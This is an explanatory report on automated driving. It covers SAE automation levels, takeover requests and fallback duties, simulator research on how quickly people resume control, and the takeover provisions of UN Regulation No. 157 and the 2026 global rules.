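# Human takeover, fallback and responsibility in automated transport

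## Who is driving when a vehicle drives itself?

Automated transport means cars, ships, trains and aircraft in which a machine does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. These machines all have limits of weather, speed, route or equipment. Past those limits, either a person takes over or the machine brings the vehicle to a stop. Somebody has to decide beforehand which will happen and who is responsible for the result, because there is little time to decide while the vehicle is moving.

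For cars, the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is better known as J3016. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736.

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h (27.8 metres a second) while the person in the driving seat watches a film. A few hundred metres ahead, cones close off the lane, and the system cannot handle this. Whether the person is doing anything wrong, and whether they must act in the next few seconds, depends on how the manufacturer designed the system. There may be nothing visible from the seat that shows how it was designed.

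### The driving task and the conditions for it

J3016 divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is choosing whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, which includes picking a speed, checking mirrors and deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making small, nearly automatic corrections to steering and braking. The "dynamic driving task" consists of the tactical and operational parts, performed in real time, so someone who only enters a destination performs none of it.

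SAE International counts watching the road as part of driving, just like steering. This includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects, and preparing to respond to them. A system that steers and brakes perfectly but relies on a human to notice traffic cones is therefore doing only part of the driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of it for as long as it is engaged. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify as driving automation at any level, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

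Nearly every system also has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, daylight, traffic density and clear lane markings. Together they form a single domain, and the system works as designed only when all of them hold. A brief lapse in one condition does not necessarily count as leaving the domain. J3016 gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. It can handle a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or following the car ahead, but it issues a takeover request if the lines stay faded for longer.

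The manufacturer sets the limits of a vehicle's operational design domain, sometimes for business as well as technical reasons, so the same lane closure may fall outside one vehicle's domain and inside another's. One of SAE International's sample domains excludes roads under construction. In another of its examples, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and gets past them with advice from a remote human.

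### Who drives, who watches, who acts

The levels are easiest to tell apart by asking who drives, who watches the road, and who acts when something goes wrong.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who acts when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Wherever the human drives |
| 1 | Human; the system steers or controls speed | Human | Human | Limited domain |
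| 2 | Human; the system steers and controls speed | Human | Human | Limited domain |
| 3 | ADS | ADS | Human fallback user | Limited domain |
| 4 | ADS | ADS | ADS | Limited domain |
| 5 | ADS | ADS | ADS | Wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

At Level 2 the human is the driver throughout. The system steers and controls the speed, but the human must supervise it continuously, watch for anything it misses and correct it immediately. A person who watches a film in a Level 2 car is still the driver, and is failing to do this. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, leaves responsibility with the driver even when the system starts a manoeuvre.

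At Level 3, the ADS takes over both driving and watching the road, so the person may look away. That person becomes the fallback user and must remain "receptive", which J3016 compares to being able to notice a fire alarm go off without having monitored it. The fallback user must respond to a takeover request and to a failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a tyre bursting and the car pulling hard to the left, but is not expected to notice the glass dropping out of a door mirror. Watching a film is compatible with the role if the viewer can still respond, but sleeping is not.

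At Level 4, the person in the driving seat is a passenger and no longer has a duty to take over. If the ADS fails or reaches the edge of its domain, it performs the fallback itself and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may prompt the person to drive when the motorway ends, but if they are asleep, it has to stop safely without them.

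The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether the system is guaranteed to stop safely without human help. Some Level 3 systems can pull over unaided when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they still need the human where there is no shoulder.

A higher level of automation does not mean a better car. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the user and the system to do, so an inspector cannot determine the level by testing the car. The levels describe expected roles and are not evidence of what anyone actually did. A fallback user who falls asleep is still the fallback user, and a Level 4 prototype with a test driver at the wheel is still Level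 4.

These definitions date from April 2021, and a newer edition has probably replaced them. Nimonik, a reseller of standards, lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) as the current revision, dated 20 September 2026 and 52 pages long, up from 41. Its summary describes Level 5 as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive, whereas the 2021 summary uses the phrase "full driving automation". A single reseller's listing is weak evidence, however, and an undated listing at another seller, DIN Media, still shows SAE International's 2021 text as current. The ISO version is also under revision. That work began in August 2023, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2023).

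### The same ride with different duties

A car that steers itself, keeps its distance from the lorry in front and sometimes changes lane could be a Level 3 car or one of the newer Level 2 cars that allow hands off the wheel and start lane changes on their own. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users may find these Level 2 cars especially hard to tell from Level 3. When cones close the lane ahead, the person in a Level 3 car is allowed to wait for the takeover request, but the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for spotting the cones and may get no takeover request, since the system may fail to recognise the closure.

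A Level 2 car approved under the UN rules checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, and warns them if not. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered. It also says that the better the system performs, the more the driver trusts it and the less they supervise it, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

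Product names probably add to confusion about who is driving. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which names containing "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. The same research found that 92% of consumers in Europe thought self-driving cars were already on sale, at a time when nobody there could yet buy even a Level 3 car. In a separate study, four of ten commercial vehicles had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function. Kim and colleagues add less evidence of their own, from a three-hour workshop with seven experts, so most of the evidence for widespread confusion comes from the earlier studies. They also looked through owners' manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, and found brand names instead of SAE levels. Owners therefore have to work out their role from the manual's description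 of what the driver must do.

The market has recently moved towards systems that make it harder to tell who is driving. Drivers in Germany could watch a film or read a book at Level 3 at up to 60 km/h in a BMW and 95 km/h in a Mercedes, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, so the car in the example is going slightly faster than either system allowed. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped its system, the first of its kind on sale in the United States. BMW followed in February. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributed the decision to high cost and the few situations in which drivers could use the feature, and reported that the focus would stay on "Level 2+". The human is still driving in a Level 2+ car, but J3016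 has no such level and rejects fractional or qualified levels because they blur the division of roles.

### Four events that look alike

When people speak of a human "taking over" or a system "switching off", they may mean any of four things.

A human starts an override, for example by grabbing the wheel to steer round traffic cones. At Level 2 this does not change who is driving, because the human was already the driver. At Level 3 it does, and the automated driving system (ADS) must hand over control immediately, because the fallback user may have felt something the ADS does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may delay the handover. J3016 gives the example of a car in a tight high-speed convoy, where an instant handover could leave the human with gaps too small to manage, so the system first moves the car out of the convoy.

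A Level 3 ADS is still driving when it issues a takeover request. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene"; the term in UN and UK texts is "transition demand". The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds while the fallback user stops watching a film, for instance, and looks at the road. The car may slow down during that time if, for instance, a radar sensor has failed. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in five seconds and 278 metres in ten. A Level 4 car may sound a similar chime, but its passenger can safely ignore it.

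Immediate disengagement gives the user no time to respond. In J3016's example, a camera fails in a car with simple steering assistance, and the warning appears just as the assistance stops. This is tolerable only if a human is already driving and watching. A Level 3 system is designed to disengage only after giving the user time to respond, unless the user takes over sooner. A Level 4 system disengages, if at all, only after the car has stopped safely or a driver has taken over.

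The machine may also stop the vehicle itself, and J3016 distinguishes between two ways of doing so. A Level 4 ADS that steers to the hard shoulder, parks and switches on the hazard lights has performed the fallback. A Level 3 car whose user never responds to a request to take over may instead brake to a halt in its own lane. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a function of the vehicle rather than of the ADS. Many Level 2 cars do something similar, and the UN rules require it of the systems they cover when a driver ignores the warnings. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is in much more danger than one on the shoulder.

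The differences matter a good deal when assigning fault after a crash. A log showing that the system was off two seconds before impact could mean that the driver overrode it, that a fallback user ignored a request to take over until time ran out, or that the system shut off without warning.

### Who might have to answer

The person watching the film is a negligent driver at Level 2, a fallback user at Level 3 and a passenger at Level 4. The manufacturer chose the level, set the operational design domain and defined proper use. If the car belongs to a driverless fleet, an operator checks that it is fit for the road, sends it out and deals with the police after an incident. A remote operator may provide remote assistance, advising the vehicle while it continues to drive itself, or may take over the steering and braking, which is remote driving and makes them the driver. Under J3016, owning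 the car does not in itself give the owner a role in driving it. The standard gives the insurer no role either, though the insurer may be the first to pay and may then try to recover the money from one of the other parties.

The level of automation does not determine who is liable. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal" and warns that words like "driver" and "operator" may mean something else in law. It avoids the word "control" for the human's or the system's role because lawyers and engineers use it so differently. It did, however, largely adopt its levels from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. Lawmakers may borrow the levels, as UN Regulation No 171 does when it identifies its systems as Level 2, but the legal duty comes from the rule that borrows them. More such rules are coming.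 China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the formal approval in June of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems.

Three questions remain about the Level 3 car approaching the cones. How early must it issue the takeover request, given that it travels 27.8 metres every second? What should it do if the person keeps watching the film? If it hits something, who is responsible, and does that mean paying compensation, facing prosecution, or having to explain and repair the fault? Under J3016, the ADS was driving and the person was supposed to be ready, but a court could accept both points and still have to decide who was liable.

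## How quickly and how well do people take over?

In the Level 3 car approaching the cones, the person watching a film has to take over driving before the lane ends. In well over a hundred experiments, nearly all of them in driving simulators, people took just under three seconds on average to start steering or braking. At that point, many people do not yet know what is around them.

### From the chime to a steady car

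A takeover has several steps, and some of them overlap. At roadworks, for example, a driver who has been watching a film hears a chime, looks up and puts down whatever they are holding. They put their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals. They work out why they have to take over, where the cones begin and whether anything is coming up in the next lane. Then they decide whether to brake or change lane, do it, and bring the car back to a steady speed and course.

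The physical steps of a takeover are quick. In simulators, people typically look at the road within about a second of the request and touch the wheel within about two. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites experiments in which the time people took to get into position hardly changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the scene takes longer, and how long depends on how complex the scene is. A startled person can therefore brake or swerve well before knowing whether a lorry is behind them.

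Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate control input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel, since smaller movements only steady the car. Others measure to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so two published takeover times may cover different intervals.

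The quality of a takeover is separate from its speed. It covers how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to hitting something, whether the driver checks the mirrors, and how frightening the takeover feels. Liang and colleagues found 38 such measures in use and no agreed standard. The measures can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard may stay well clear of the obstacle ahead but endanger the car behind.

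### The seven-second budget and what came after it

Many later researchers adopted the seven-second warning tested in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. In a BMW simulator, 32 BMW employees rode along a motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a screen. The car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and an alarm sounded either five or seven seconds before they would hit it. On average, their first deliberate input came 2.10 seconds after the five-second alarm and 2.89 seconds after the seven-second one. People used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting, which left about 1.2 more for the manoeuvre.

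They did not drive well in either case. Their hardest braking or swerving averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds and 5.7 m/s² with seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures were two to three times those of a comparison group who had been driving by hand all along. Fewer than half looked over their shoulder before changing lane. Gold and colleagues had kept the next lane empty, and they warned that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups. They had only 15 and 13 people left to analyse, and they did not show that seven seconds was enough.

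People take over faster when an alarm sounds seconds before a crash than when the handover is planned, as at a motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested non-urgent takeovers with 26 drivers, who either read a newspaper or watched the system until it prompted them to take over. At a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), responses took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. Eriksson warned against using lead times from emergency experiments, such as seven seconds, for routine handovers, because rushing drivers could cause swerving and harsh braking. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, put the typical difference between hurried and unhurried takeovers at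 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. People take longer when they have more time, so a long takeover time may only mean that a calm driver checked the mirrors and adjusted the seat, while a short one may mean an emergency. Zhang and colleagues therefore argued that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average, and said that their figures could not show how much time is safe to allow for a takeover.

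Later work has paid more attention to how much time people have left after the first input. Liang and colleagues call this the takeover buffer, so that:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

A review of experiments that had recommended a time budget for takeovers found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of a good budget comes after the driver has started to steer or brake. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers judged success differently. In one study, older people said they preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review also proposes that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly worsen, because people may take a very early request for a false alarm. This proposed relationship has not yet been fitted to data.

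In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) at Delft University of Technology tested the buffer on 57 people in a simulator, at the same 100 km/h as the car approaching the cones. Each person did nine takeovers, one for every combination of three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task, and always had seven seconds to get round a crash. Nobody hit anything. Denser traffic made all six measures worse, from the force of the braking to how risky the takeover felt. The memory task made people less satisfied and more worried and brought them closer to a collision, but it had no clear effect on how hard they braked or steered. People did best with a buffer of five or six seconds, and they generally wanted a time budget of more than seven seconds.

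The Delft team used those preferences to build a rule for an adaptive time budget. The system predicts how long a driver will need, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. Oddly, a driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds gets 8.4 seconds, which is less than the 9.35 seconds given to a driver predicted to need 3.0.

A more serious problem is that everyone in the experiment had the same seven seconds, so a buffer of five or six seconds means that the person responded in one or two. Those people may have done better because they were quicker or the scene was easier, not because they had more time left. No participant experienced an adaptive time budget. The rule was only modestly better than a flat seven seconds at predicting participants' stated preferences, with an average error 13% smaller.

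### What makes a takeover slower or worse

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments and found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Moving the arms back to the wheel seems to take longer than noticing the request. A person watching a film would therefore probably take over faster if it were playing on the dashboard than on a phone in their hand.

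Sleepiness probably impairs takeovers more, though fewer experiments have tested it. In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare, people whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert people with nothing else to do. In an experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers had five seconds to take over, and fatigued drivers braked harder, steered along worse paths and had a greater risk of crashing than alert ones.

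Surrounding traffic added about half a second to takeover time in the pooled studies, since drivers have more to check before moving. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers react more slowly, but they may also be more cautious and less absorbed in other activities. The later review by Liang and colleagues includes one experiment in which older people who were reading took 4.33 seconds to take over, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, and another that found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues wanted future studies to include people over 80.

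People were about one second faster the second time they took over than the first. Because of this practice effect, the published averages understate how long a first takeover takes, as 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. In the Delft experiment, a takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, whereas the owner of a good Level 3 car might go weeks without one.

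The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) summarises it as automation leaving people with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Level 3 removes the first job but keeps the second. Bainbridge argued that skills fade when people do not use them, so better automation gives its operators less practice. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than routine operation.

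Better automation can still be worthwhile. If requests become ten times rarer, the total number of bad takeovers falls unless the share that go badly rises at least tenfold. But a failure rate measured in a simulator, where people take over every few minutes, is likely to be too low for a request that comes once a season. The one-second gain within a single session is also weak evidence about skill over months, because people may only have learned what the alarm sounded like.

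### The people who run out of time

The average takeover time is a poor guide to who will take over too late. Most people respond fairly quickly, but some take much longer, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher average takeover time also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical person tends to make the slowest responses even slower.

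A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the right general shape: a hump on the left and a long tail on the right. If the mean is *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, then

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

and the share of people who take longer than *b* seconds is 1 − Φ((ln *b* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For the older readers, with a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84, σ is 0.407 and μ is 1.383. With *b* = 7 the share is 8.3%, and with *b* = 10 it is 1.2%.

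The table applies the same calculation to three groups, using means and standard deviations from the review by Liang and colleagues. The last column allows another four seconds after the first input for getting round the cones. This was the shortest buffer that met the target collision rate in one of the experiments they reviewed.

| Group | Mean (standard deviation), seconds | No input within 7 s | No input within 10 s | Less than 4 s left from a 10 s budget |
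|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people reading, little urgency | 4.33 (1.84) | 8.3% | 1.2% | 16% |
| Younger people reading, little urgency | 3.61 (1.79) | 5.0% | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| Mixed ages watching video, high urgency | 1.97 (0.95) | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

The older readers' average response time is well under seven seconds, but about one in twelve of them would miss a seven-second budget. A ten-second budget, the figure in the UN rules, cuts that to about one in eighty. That is still 12,000 late responses per million requests, and one person in six would start to act with too little time left for the manoeuvre. A takeover specification should therefore state what share of people may miss the budget and under which conditions, and it should include the time people need after their first input.

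The percentages depend heavily on the assumed curve. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of the older readers beyond ten seconds, a twelfth of the log-normal figure. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted the averages of their studies better than a bell curve, but this does not prove that it fits individual people.

The real tail of response times may well be longer. On the older readers' curve, fewer than one response in 400,000 would take as long as 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton recorded one that slow among only 26 drivers, although those drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also point out that published averages leave out people who never responded.

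### Abrupt handovers and gradual ones

Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers, 12 of whom drove Teslas, for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*. Some found handovers predictable because they had learned what the car could not cope with, while others found them frightening. One said that where roadworks had removed the lane markings, the car would "just be like, nope, your turn". Another described the car handing back control just before a sharp bend on a country road.

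Some drivers also took over by accident. The system required steady pressure on the wheel to confirm that they were there, but a slightly firmer grip or a light touch on the brake switched it off. One driver said of finding himself in control, "Oh, I didn't want it." Most of the cars were Level 2, in which the driver is supposed to be watching. A sample of 16 volunteers is not enough to establish how common such events are.

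Some researchers have tried to spread the handover out. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, studied a car that stepped down to partial automation at its limit, so that the person had to start watching the road but did not have to do all the driving at once. Shehmar and colleagues went further and let the human and the machine steer together for a few seconds. They gave the human a share of the authority, α, which depends on how far the car has strayed from its intended path:

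α = 1 − min(0.5 + *k*₁ε<sub>y</sub> + *k*₂ε<sub>ψ</sub>, 1)

Here ε<sub>y</sub> is the sideways error, ε<sub>ψ</sub> is the heading error, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly each counts. A driver who keeps exactly to the path has half the authority, and one who strays has less.

In computer simulations of lane changes at 120 km/h, this method produced smaller errors than an abrupt switch. For one simulated driver, it roughly halved the range of steering inputs. The simulations used steering models fitted to ten real drivers, but no real person experienced the handover. The formula keeps the human's share of control at or below one half until the transition ends, when it jumps to 100%.

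Gradual transfer requires the system to identify the right path and help the driver follow it. This is a more basic limit at the cones, where the system requests a takeover because it cannot handle the closure. The method looks more useful for planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, than for situations the system cannot interpret.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. The quality of the simulator made no significant difference to average takeover times. But knowing that they cannot get hurt may make people slower in any simulator than they would be on a road, while expecting a takeover may make them faster. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which real cars and moving simulators gave comparable results, but also a warning that people may underestimate their speed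 in a virtual environment. Zhang and colleagues think that the direction of an effect may carry over to real roads even where the exact number of seconds does not. If so, the finding that holding a phone slows people down is more reliable than the estimate that it slows them by 1.33 seconds.

Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. The review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. Most of these drivers were probably trained testers with their eyes on the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over. Neither these drivers nor the simulator volunteers resemble an ordinary owner who has not had a takeover request for weeks. Such owners will be harder to study now that BMW and Mercedes have withdrawn their Level 3 systems.

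Simulator experiments also assume that the car detects its own limits in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations they could not handle. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

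### Can someone who may look away be the fallback?

There is a strong case that people cannot always take over in time. People who are allowed to read will sometimes respond slowly, and those who are allowed to relax will sometimes fall asleep despite the rules. Takeover requests also become rarer as the system improves, so people fall out of practice. Allowing more time reduces the number of people who respond too late, but never to zero, and when a fleet of cars makes millions of requests, some will go to the slowest people.

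A defender of Level 3 can reply that the person does not need to be dependable. If the time budget is long and the car stops by itself when nobody responds, a slow or sleeping user leads to a stopped car rather than a collision. The simulator in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* worked this way for participants allowed to sleep on a seat reclined to 45 degrees. The system raised the backrest, sounded an alarm for 30 seconds and then stopped the car.

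The automatic stop works well when people do not respond, but less well when they respond badly, because steering or braking normally switches the automation off and cancels the stop. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds, before understanding the situation, loses the other eight seconds of a ten-second warning. Longer warnings also require the car to detect trouble far ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels 833 metres in 30 seconds. Detection at that distance is feasible for roadworks marked on a digital map, but not for a mattress that has just fallen off a lorry.

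A Level 3 car has a fallback user because there is sometimes nowhere safe to stop. In those situations, an automatic stop is a poor substitute for someone who can keep driving.

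## When and how should the system ask a human to take over?

The maker of a Level 3 car has to plan the takeover well before anyone drives the car. A complete takeover specification states which events trigger a request, how long the person has to respond, and what signals they get as time runs out. It also states how the car checks that someone is able to respond, which actions count as a deliberate takeover, when the human becomes the driver, and what the car does if no one responds.

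*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers all of these points for one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping. It applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, in practice mostly motorways. National authorities use it to approve car models before sale, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties.

The first version came into force on 22 January 2021 and allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Germany had already proposed a limit of 130 km/h in September 2020. An amended text, the "01 series", has allowed that speed since 4 January 2023. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself during an automatic stop, so the car in the example would need that ability.

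### What triggers a request, and how early

The amended text distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones (paragraphs 2.4 and 2.5). A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit where the trip leaves the motorway. An unplanned event is "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening". Examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

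The car also issues a request when a fault occurs, or when the user leaves the seat or seems unable to respond. It does the same if the user presses a pedal or switches on the indicator firmly enough to rule out accidental input. The manufacturer must declare every type of situation in which the car will issue a request (5.4.1).

As a general goal, the request must come early enough for the driver to take over safely (5.4.2). For a planned event, it must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event even if nobody responds (5.4.2.1). For an unplanned event or a fault, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem (5.4.2.2 and 5.4.2.3).

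A lane closure can count as either a planned or an unplanned event. The regulation lists road construction among the unplanned events, but a closure already on the car's map when the person switches the system on fits the definition of a planned event. The two rules give very different amounts of warning. The automatic stop may not normally begin until ten seconds after the request, and a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for such a stop under the regulation, takes another 96 metres. A request for a planned closure therefore has to come at least 374 metres before the closure, unless the car slows down while it waits.

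No such distance applies to an unplanned closure, but the regulation does set a minimum forward sensor range of 90 metres for a system with a top speed of 100 km/h (7.1.1). At that speed, the car covers 90 metres in 3.2 seconds. The minimum range assumes braking at 5 m/s², which takes 77 metres and leaves about half a second to react. The range is long enough for the system to stop the car, but it gives a person watching a film far too little time to take over.

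A car that first detects the cones at 90 metres must therefore issue the request and brake hard almost at once. It stops in the motorway lane about six seconds later, when the person still has four of their ten seconds left, so someone who responds after eight seconds takes over a stationary car. The regulation permits this because the system may stop during the request if an obstacle blocks the way (5.4.3).

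### The ten seconds

A takeover request starts with a visual signal, plus a sound, a vibration or another physical warning (6.4.1). The display must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. A film on a built-in screen must stop when the request starts (6.1.4). This rule does not cover a film on a phone, although the pooled experiments found that holding a device slows people down more than a hands-free visual task does.

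If the person has not taken over after four seconds, or 111 metres, the warning must by then be stronger and include something they can feel. It stays at that level until the request ends. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow down but may not stop without a reason such as an obstacle.

If there is still no response, the automatic stop begins, "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand" (5.4.4.1). This is the minimum wait for a response, and the clause sets no maximum. It does not guarantee ten seconds' warning before the car reaches danger.

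The system may not switch itself off while it waits for the driver to take over. A request ends only when the driver has taken over or the automatic stop has begun (5.4.4). If a collision is imminent, the system has to keep braking or steering until the danger has passed or the driver switches it off (5.3.3). These clauses are relevant to a worry in the Chinese car industry that a system might exit automated driving just before a crash, as described in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026) for the business news outlet Yicai.

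After a severe failure, the system may begin the automatic stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds (5.4.4.1.1). A severe vehicle failure is one that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe system failure is a very unlikely breakdown of an essential part, such as an electronic control unit. A single failed sensor does not usually count as severe, so the system issues a takeover request at once and the ten-second wait still applies. The manufacturer must declare which failures trigger the automatic stop without the wait.

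Under the regulation, a system that can no longer meet its other requirements after a severe failure need only "aim at enabling a safe transition of control back to the driver". The driver may therefore have the least time to take over when the car is hardest to drive.

### Is anyone able to respond?

The car must continuously check that a human is available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt (6.1.2). While the driver is seated, the car checks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. The driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds (6.1.3.1). Otherwise, the car gives a distinctive warning, followed by a takeover request after at most 15 seconds.

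A person absorbed in a film blinks and moves, so they will normally pass the check. A person who falls asleep may not fail it for 30 seconds. The warning can then last 15 seconds, and the request at least another ten before the car starts to stop. That adds up to 55 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres at 100 km/h. The delay does little harm on a clear road, because the system is still driving. But if the cones appear in the first half-minute, the request goes to a sleeping person whom the car still classifies as available.

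The manufacturer chooses the signs and must justify the choice with evidence. None of the signs named in the regulation measures how tired the person is or how long they would need to understand what is happening on a busy road.

### What counts as taking over

Only a few actions may switch the system off. The driver can use a dedicated control, which must have some protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press (6.2.4). They can also steer with enough force for long enough, or hold the wheel and brake or accelerate (6.2.5.1). Once a takeover request or an automatic stop is under way, taking hold of the wheel is enough, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive (6.2.5.2). The driver counts as attentive if they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head is turned towards the driving task (6.3.1.1).

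If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the system stays on and issues a takeover request. This should prevent some of the accidental takeovers that American drivers described to Perry and Ammari, in which a light touch on the brake gave them control.

The attentiveness check also partly solves the problem of a person grabbing the wheel too early. Someone who reaches for the wheel while still looking at the screen does not switch the system off just by holding it. The force needed to override the steering must also vary with attentiveness, presumably so that a person who is not looking has to push harder. The system may also weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision (6.3.6).

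But looking at the road is much quicker than understanding it, so a startled driver could still pass the check and take control without knowing what is in the next lane. A stricter check would have to test whether the driver had looked at the right things, such as the mirror on the side they are about to steer towards. It would also sometimes refuse control to a driver who had seen a danger the system missed.

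The transfer is complete when the system switches off. The symbol for automated driving disappears, and a sound marks the change unless the request had already included one (6.4.2.3). The human then does all the steering, braking and accelerating, because the regulation forbids an automatic switch to continuous driver assistance (6.2.6). This rules out the staged handover that Gold and colleagues studied. The regulation allows only a corrective steering aid that gradually fades, and safety systems such as emergency braking. Drivers are less likely to be unsure whether the car is still steering, but they have to take on the whole task at once.

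### The global rules of 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one motorway function. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems in general. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the package also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without driver controls.

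The two texts have different legal effects. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 treaty to which the United States belongs. It does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start the process of bringing some or all of the text into its own rules, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds it cannot.

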